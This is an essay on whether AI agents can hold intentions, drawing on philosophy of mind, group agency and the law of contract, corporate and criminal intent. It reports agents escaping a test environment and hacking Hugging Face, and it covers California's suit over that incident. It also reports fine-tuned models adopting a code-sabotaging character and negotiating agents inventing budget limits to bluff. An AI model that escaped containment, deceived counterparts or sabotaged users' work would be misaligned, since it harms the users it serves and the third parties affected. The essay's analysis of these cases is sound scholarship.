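In *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Murray Shanahan and colleagues suggest describing a chatbot as playing a character. We can then say that the character "knows" or "thinks" something without claiming that the language model literally does. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) treats chatbots that discuss their own consciousness in the same way, without either believing what they say or dismissing them as parrots. In *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (2023), Mallory similarly understands conversations with chatbots as a kind of make-believe.

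In some cases, the intention belongs only to a character the system is playing. Suppose a user asks a text-only chatbot to be a pirate, and it writes that it sees a ship and will bury its gold tonight. The system has seen no ship, has no gold, and does nothing towards burying any. The pirate sees the ship and intends to bury the gold only within the story. This kind of intention can exist without real perception only because the intention is itself part of the fiction.

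Clara's booking is different because the airline takes real money from her account. An actor who plays a waiter at a party and really brings the guests soup intends to bring it, even though he is only pretending to be a waiter. Likewise, the agent may be playing a helpful assistant, but something real still has to choose the flight.

*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) argues that a character in a conversation has a mind if treating it as having one allows accurate and reliable predictions, and that the language model merely runs the simulation. This combines the idea of a character with the idea of a real pattern. If this is right, the assistant is much less like Sherlock Holmes than it first seemed, and can intend to book a flight.

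### Where in the system

Saying "the agent" still doesn't settle which thing has the intention. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), Chalmers compares several candidates. To set aside the dispute about real minds, he speaks of "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires", which a system has if its behaviour makes sense as that of something with beliefs and desires. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, list his criteria. The thing we talk to should:

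- actually process what we type and produce the answers;
- last through the conversation;
- have coherent beliefs and desires;
- have the beliefs and desires it appears to have;
- form a single system.

Chalmers rejects the trained network because it is an abstract object, doesn't change during a conversation, and behaves very differently in different conversations. If nothing in the network changes when Clara writes, the network may contain a general tendency to be helpful, but it can't contain the plan to send Clara to Pisa.

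The machines running the network are no better candidates for holding the intention. A data centre in New York may process one of Clara's messages and a centre in Texas the next, while the same chips also process a stranger's request for a poem. So Chalmers considers the network as it runs in one conversation, whichever machines it runs on. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* compares this to an online shopping cart. Computers all over the world may store and display the cart, but it is real, and the shoes a customer puts in it are still there an hour later.

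In the middle of a conversation, a service may switch from a fast network to a slower one that reasons more. Chalmers therefore prefers the thread, the sequence in which each running network takes over the conversation from the one before. According to Lehigh University's *Selfridge Lecture* notice, he draws parallels with the television series *Severance*, in which office workers have one self at work and another at home, with separate memories but the same body. One set of machines can likewise support many threads. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, complains that this account is mostly about mechanics and leaves out experience, though that matters less if an intention doesn't have to be conscious.

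Jonathan Birch doubts that anything lasts through a conversation. The network runs once for every token, and he argues that only the written transcript and the unchanging network connect one run to the next, which is too little to make a persisting subject. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the runs are connected much more richly. For each token, the network stores a "value", which contains information, and a "key", which indicates what kind of information it is. At later tokens, it compares a "query" with the stored keys and draws on the values whose keys match best. Llama 3 70B, a medium-sized language model, stores 8 sets of keys and values per token in each of its 80 layers. By the 101st token, that makes 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 links to earlier tokens, each carrying 128 numbers.

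Birch could answer that these numbers add no information, because the software can delete them and compute them again from the transcript. That is true, but it doesn't make them irrelevant to intention. Claude 3.5 Haiku's plan to end a line with "rabbit" shaped the line before that word was in the transcript, and it was still a plan even if someone could reconstruct it.

Beckmann and Butlin also think that the stored keys and values are a reason to attribute the intention to the single running network rather than to the thread. If another network takes over from Clara's, it has to work out the plan from the text, like a travel agent who takes over a colleague's client and reads the notes. She may adopt the plan and finish the booking, but we would normally say that she now has an intention of her own.

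Beckmann and Butlin take characters more seriously than Chalmers does. Some models that researchers trained further on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, took on a broadly malicious character that also appeared in unrelated conversations. Other researchers have found directions in a network's activity that correspond to such characters. So a character has a basis inside the network, and might hold intentions either within one conversation or across all the conversations where it appears. A plan for Clara's Saturday could belong only to the character in her conversation, but a general aim, such as sabotaging users' code, could belong to the character across all its conversations.

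| Candidate | Could it have the plan to fly Clara to Pisa? | What reaches it from outside |
|---|---|---|
| The trained network | No, it is the same before and after | Nothing |
| The machines | Hardly, they change during the conversation and serve other people too | Text from many conversations |
| The network running on this conversation | Yes, until another network takes over | Clara's messages and the results of commands |
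| The thread | Yes, until the conversation ends | The same |
| The character | Yes, as long as the character stays the same | The same, as the character would take it |
| The whole system, with its tools and files | Yes, and a saved plan can outlast the conversation | The same, plus anything the tools deal with by themselves |

List prefers the whole system. On his account, free will belongs to the agent that the computer implements rather than to the computer, just as it belongs to a person rather than to her brain. The whole system is the most natural choice for Clara's agent, because booking the flight took the tools as well as the network. Whether the holder of an intention has any input can depend on what we take the holder to be. If it is the trained network, it receives nothing, but it also can't hold this particular plan.

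Asking the system doesn't help identify who holds the intention, because its answer can depend on how the user frames the question. In *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025), a user asks Claude what it means by "I". When the discussion is about a single conversation, Claude denies being a stable being that persists through time, but when the user brings up another conversation going on at the same moment, it describes two parallel and equally valid versions of itself.

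### Groups, and agents that think "we"

Companies are a useful comparison because they have no brain either. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that an organised group can be an agent in its own right. They rely partly on cases where a group's view differs from its members' views. Suppose three directors will open an office in Rome only if there is demand for it and they can find staff.

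| | Is there demand? | Can we find staff? | Should we open the office? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First director | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second director | Yes | No | No |
| Third director | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the company's rule is to vote on each of the two reasons and act on the results, it will open the office even though most of its directors think it shouldn't. It then looks for premises, hires people and turns down a lease in Milan that it can no longer afford. This looks like a plan in Bratman's sense, and it isn't simply the sum of what the directors wanted.

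The philosopher Kendy Hess rejects the objection that companies are puppets moved by outside forces, arguing that they act from their own reasons and sources of action. Companies still give only limited support to the idea that there can be intention without a conscious subject. The company presumably feels nothing, but the directors who read the reports and sign the lease do have feelings. A team of software agents could follow the same voting rule, but whether it would have intentions depends partly on whether its members can have beliefs.

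In an ordinary company, each director knows which member of the group she is. Roelofs (2017), in *Rational Agency without Self-Knowledge*, asks whether agents could do without this knowledge and think only in terms of "we". The question bears on Baker's claim that an agent must be able to think of itself as "I". Roelofs imagines a couple, Alfie and Bettie, living about a century from now with implants connecting their brains.

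If someone asks Alfie why he is cooking, he might say that he didn't know whether he or Bettie was cooking, but that they are doing it because guests are coming. He has given a reason, so the cooking still seems intentional. If Bettie realises that the trousers on one pair of "our" legs are on fire, her decision to take them off has to be able to move Alfie's hands without her first asking him. Tyler Burge argued that a thinker needs "I" to distinguish the beliefs it can correct immediately from those it can only persuade someone else to change. Roelofs replies that "we" could serve this purpose if Alfie and Bettie automatically shared their evidence and could correct each other's beliefs as directly as their own.

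Carol Rovane would object that they have then become a single agent with two bodies. Roelofs thinks that a whole and its parts can be agents at the same time, and even that each of us might be made up of smaller agents without knowing it. Someone who doubts this can still agree that the couple acts intentionally and disagree only about how many agents there are. Roelofs doesn't claim that an agent could do without every first-person concept, and leaves open that it may need some more basic awareness of itself.

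Software agents could come closer to this than people can. In the example of the company with ten agents, agent 7 kept overspending until it learned that it was agent 7. If all ten shared their records and any of them could stop any payment, the thought "we have overspent" would be enough to make them stop the overspending. Stopping a payment would then be no accident, but there might be no answer to the question of which agent intended it.

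## How law ascribes intent to things without minds

If Clara's agent buys a ticket she doesn't want, a court may have to decide whether she must pay for it, even if philosophers never agree on who intended the purchase. Courts have long faced this kind of problem with companies, which also buy things, though few people think a company has a mind like a person's. Judges have several ways to ascribe an intention to someone, and some work even if nobody had that intention.

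### A farm sold as a joke

In Lucy v. Zehmer, a 1954 Virginia case, a man named Zehmer signed an agreement to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. Gervais and Nay (2026) explain in *The Phantom Agent* that the court disregarded his private intention and considered what his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed to the buyer. Lawyers call this standard objective assent. A buyer can't look into a seller's mind, and contracts would be of little use if either side could back out by claiming to have been joking.

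American legislators have applied the same idea to software. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) quotes a Connecticut statute under which two electronic agents can make a contract for their users even if no person knew about or reviewed their actions. According to Gervais and Nay, the intent that contract law requires comes from a user's decision to deploy the software for buying and selling.

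Under rules like these, if Clara let her agent buy tickets, she would probably have to pay for the flight to Pisa, although she had never thought of going there. If the agent had instead spent €300, ignoring her limit of €200, she would probably still owe the money, because the airline can't see her instructions. This rule, called apparent authority, applies if she has led the airline to reasonably believe that the agent may buy tickets for her. Gervais and Nay add that unpredictability has never been a complete defence, since human agents also surprise the people they work for.

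Clara intended the agent to buy a ticket, but she did not specifically intend it to buy this one. The law treats her general intention as covering the purchase, whether or not the agent itself intended to buy this particular ticket.

### What a company knows

The US Supreme Court accepted in 1909 that a company can commit a crime. To convict a company, a court can attribute an employee's state of mind to it, or add together what several employees know. Suppose a bank must report any customer who withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day. One clerk gives a customer $6,000 in the morning, and another gives him $7,000 in the afternoon. Neither clerk knows that the customer has passed the limit, but a court that adds up their knowledge can find that the bank knew.

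List and Pettit's company with three directors had a plan that explained what it did next. But the bank's knowledge doesn't explain anything the bank did, because no person or file held both facts. Gervais and Nay call this kind of attribution a legal fiction, which courts accept because they need to hold powerful organisations accountable.

Neither method helps much when a software agent does something that no employee intended. A court can attribute an employee's intention to the company only if some employee had it. Combining what employees know doesn't produce an intention either, since two clerks who each intend only to serve a customer don't together intend to hide his withdrawals.

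An employer can also be liable for an employee's wrongdoing without sharing the employee's state of mind. Weil's *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?* gives the example of a nightclub, which is liable if its bouncer breaks a customer's arm by working the door too roughly, but not if he leaves his post to attack a romantic rival. Weil writes that the rule doesn't yet cover AI agents, because they are neither employees nor legal persons with duties of their own. If the law extended the rule to them, a company could be liable for harm an agent did while pursuing its assigned task, but probably not for harm it did while pursuing an unintended goal acquired in training. Courts could then no longer avoid the philosophers' question, because they would have to determine what the agent was aiming at.

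### Degrees of guilt

In a criminal case, it usually matters more what the accused person really had in mind. The Model Penal Code, an influential model for American criminal statutes, distinguishes four mental states. Bob, who burned down his garage for the insurance money and destroyed Alice's car, could have had any of them with respect to the car:

| Mental state | What it would mean for Bob |
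|---|---|
| Purpose | He starts the fire in order to destroy the car |
| Knowledge | He wants the insurance money but knows that the car will burn |
| Recklessness | He knows that the car may well be inside and starts the fire anyway |
| Negligence | He never thinks about the car, though a reasonable person would have checked |

In the original example, Bob had knowledge but not purpose, so on Ward and colleagues' definition he didn't intend to destroy the car, but an American court could well find in a civil case that he did. Ayres and Balkin quote a standard summary of the law, under which courts treat someone who goes ahead despite being substantially certain of a result "as if he had in fact desired" it.

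Gervais and Nay conclude from rules like these that legal intent is a tool for assigning responsibility and not a property of minds. They also point out that criminal courts ordinarily infer intent from conduct and circumstances. But this practice fits the ordinary view that intention is a state of mind just as well. When jurors conclude from a man's preparations that he meant to kill, they normally take the preparations as evidence of his state of mind. Contract and company law support Gervais and Nay's view better, because there a court can ascribe an intention without believing that anyone had it.

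### Judging the people behind the program

Ayres and Balkin assume that current AI programs don't have intentions the way people do. Since liability often depends on intent, people might escape it by having a program do what they would otherwise have done themselves. Ayres and Balkin therefore propose that courts should, where necessary, presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. They also propose that courts hold the people who design, maintain and use the program to standards of conduct, such as reasonable care, instead of looking for a guilty state of mind.

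One of Ayres and Balkin's examples is a chatbot that lists crimes a person never committed. In the United States, a public figure who sues for defamation must show that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Ayres and Balkin think it makes no sense to ask this about a language model. They would ask, as a court would about a defective product, whether its designers took reasonable care, for instance by testing it and filtering its output. A user who publishes the list does have intentions, so they would mostly apply the ordinary rules to her.

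Ayres and Balkin also explain why courts look for a real state of mind in people. If speakers could be liable for honest mistakes, many would keep quiet, and the public would lose valuable speech along with the harmful kind. A program has no liberty to protect and doesn't fall silent out of fear, but a small company might still withdraw a useful chatbot because it feared lawsuits. Ayres and Balkin could answer that carmakers have the same worry and have to take reasonable care anyway.

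Denying that programs have intentions is consistent with presuming that they intend foreseeable consequences, because the presumption only helps to decide who is liable. A court can apply it without taking a view on what goes on inside the program.

### Two experiments on purposeful behaviour

Gervais and Nay want courts to treat some conduct of AI systems as intentional for particular legal purposes, while still holding people responsible for it. They ran two experiments to see whether software agents show the signs that courts use to infer intent in people.

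In the first, an agent had to build a server that answers requests from other programs and checks who is sending them. The test environment had missing software, file permission errors, network port conflicts and a configuration that became corrupted halfway through. Gervais and Nay ran 50 trials and randomised the order and severity of these failures.

The agent didn't switch to a different goal in any of the 50 trials. It rarely just repeated a failed command and usually tried another approach, sometimes rewriting the program in a different language. When it gave up, it named the obstacle instead of doing something easier. Surprisingly, it succeeded most often when all four kinds of failure were present. Gervais and Nay suggest that the combination forced it to abandon a failing approach instead of patching it.

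These are signs of purpose, but the main result is less striking than it sounds. An agent that switched goals in 5% of such tasks would still have about an 8% chance of showing no switch in 50 trials. The original request also presumably stayed in the text the model read at each step, so the agent didn't have to remember its goal unaided. And it could change its approach only because it received error messages, so the experiment relied on input, as Ward and colleagues' behavioural test does.

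In the second experiment, two agents negotiated a software licence. One had instructions to keep the cost down, stay flexible and get access to the source code. The other had instructions to maximise revenue, protect its intellectual property and ensure compliance. Neither had a template or a list of tactics. All 100 sessions ended in agreement, typically in under half the permitted number of exchanges, and the contracts contained terms that appeared in neither agent's instructions. The agents also bluffed without being told to, opening with extreme demands and inventing budget limits.

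An agent that invents a budget limit seems to be using it to get a better price, as a planner would, but it could also be repeating a habit learned from written accounts of negotiations. Researchers could distinguish these by guaranteeing the agent its price and seeing whether it still bluffed. Gervais and Nay take the perfect rate of agreement as a sign of structured, strategic behaviour, but a buyer determined to keep costs down should sometimes walk away, unless every session left room for a deal that suited both sides.

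Gervais and Nay say that their experiments test selected features under controlled conditions, don't represent all AI systems, and don't establish consciousness or moral agency. They also disclose that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, designed and ran the experiments and made the preliminary evaluation with little human direction. They present this as another example of autonomy, but it also means an AI system helped judge whether AI systems behave purposefully.

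### Five factors

For deciding when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional, Gervais and Nay propose five factors:

| Factor | What strengthens the case |
|---|---|
| Autonomy and initiative | The system chooses its own means, without a person directing it at the time |
| Goal persistence | It adapts to obstacles and keeps pursuing the same goal |
| Inducement of reliance | Its design predictably leads people to trust it or become attached to it |
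| Opacity | Even its designers can't explain or reconstruct what it did |
| Deployment context | It works in a high-risk field such as healthcare, or with vulnerable people such as children |

Autonomy and persistence are also evidence about whether a system has plans, but the other factors have much less to do with that. If a company moves a tutoring program from a university to a primary school, the case for treating the program's conduct as intentional becomes stronger, although the program itself is unchanged. This is reasonable if the purpose is to protect children, but it shows that Gervais and Nay are asking something other than whether the program intends anything.

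Gervais and Nay argue that ascribing intent to AI systems does not make them legal persons in all but name, because the systems gain no rights and a person or company remains responsible. The same conduct could count as intentional in a civil case but not in a criminal one. They refuse to ascribe criminal guilt to the system itself, because nobody can meaningfully blame or punish it. Instead, they think prosecutors should look at whether the people who released the system consciously disregarded a serious risk. Experiments like Gervais and Nay's could then serve as evidence of what those people knew about how such systems behave.

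Shruti Rajagopalan, in an abstract excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), points out that companies, Hindu idols, Islamic charitable endowments and rivers have all been legal persons. Human officeholders acted for all of them, and a court could question or replace those people. A software agent may act with no identifiable person in that position.

### California's suit against OpenAI

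In July 2026, software agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The main federal hacking statute applies to someone who "intentionally" accesses a computer without permission. According to The Indian Express' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, lawyers noted that summer that no court had yet considered how to determine intent when a program causes the intrusion.

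*AI Gone Rogue* (Mondaq, 2026), written by lawyers, suggests that a company that switched off safeguards and left a network connection open could be liable under a part of the statute that mentions recklessness. But the blog post *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* points out that even this part first requires intentional access, followed by reckless damage. It argues that the intent must belong to a defendant, and that neither the model nor the company meets this requirement.

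California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, took another route on 16 November 2026, suing OpenAI for unfair competition and for creating a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a whole community. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous, and did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The complaint describes some of the models' behaviour as deceptive, but it names OpenAI's organisations as the defendants and attributes the alleged knowledge to them.

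According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), OpenAI had described the attack as evidence that agents can take dangerous actions "that no human directed". That is compatible with the state's case, since a company can foresee something it never ordered. The harder issue is what OpenAI could have known before July. The complaint cites the company's admission that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but only the cases it knew about before the attack could have warned it. The state also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had got out.

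An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The state wants court orders, any profits gained through misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per defendant for each proven violation. International Business Times' *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) noted that no court had yet ruled on the allegations.

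### Ascribed intentions and real ones

Courts find that companies intend things, though companies have no minds. Such findings may only settle how to treat the company, so they may not show that intentions can exist without a mind. In Lucy v. Zehmer, the court enforced a contract to sell a farm that Zehmer said he had signed as a joke. If he was telling the truth, he never intended to sell the farm, and the judgment against him didn't change that.

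Ascribing an intention to sell to Zehmer was useful because it protected a buyer who had relied on his word. A follower of Dennett might reply that having an intention just means being something to which it is useful to ascribe one, but the intentional stance is useful for prediction. Anyone who had assumed that Zehmer intended to sell would have wrongly expected him to hand over the farm, when in fact he fought the sale in court.

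There is also usually a person with a real intention or awareness of risk, such as Clara when she gives her agent access to her account. The legal examples mostly show that someone can be responsible for an act without having intended that particular act. They don't show that the act was intentional even though nobody intended it.

They also don't show whether intention requires perception. A program can make a contract without any senses, and courts make a tiger's owner pay for the harm it does without asking what the tiger intended, even though its senses are excellent. In the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* (2026), Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security officer at a software company, compares the AI developers to a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked. The owner is responsible because he knew what could happen, whatever the tiger intended.
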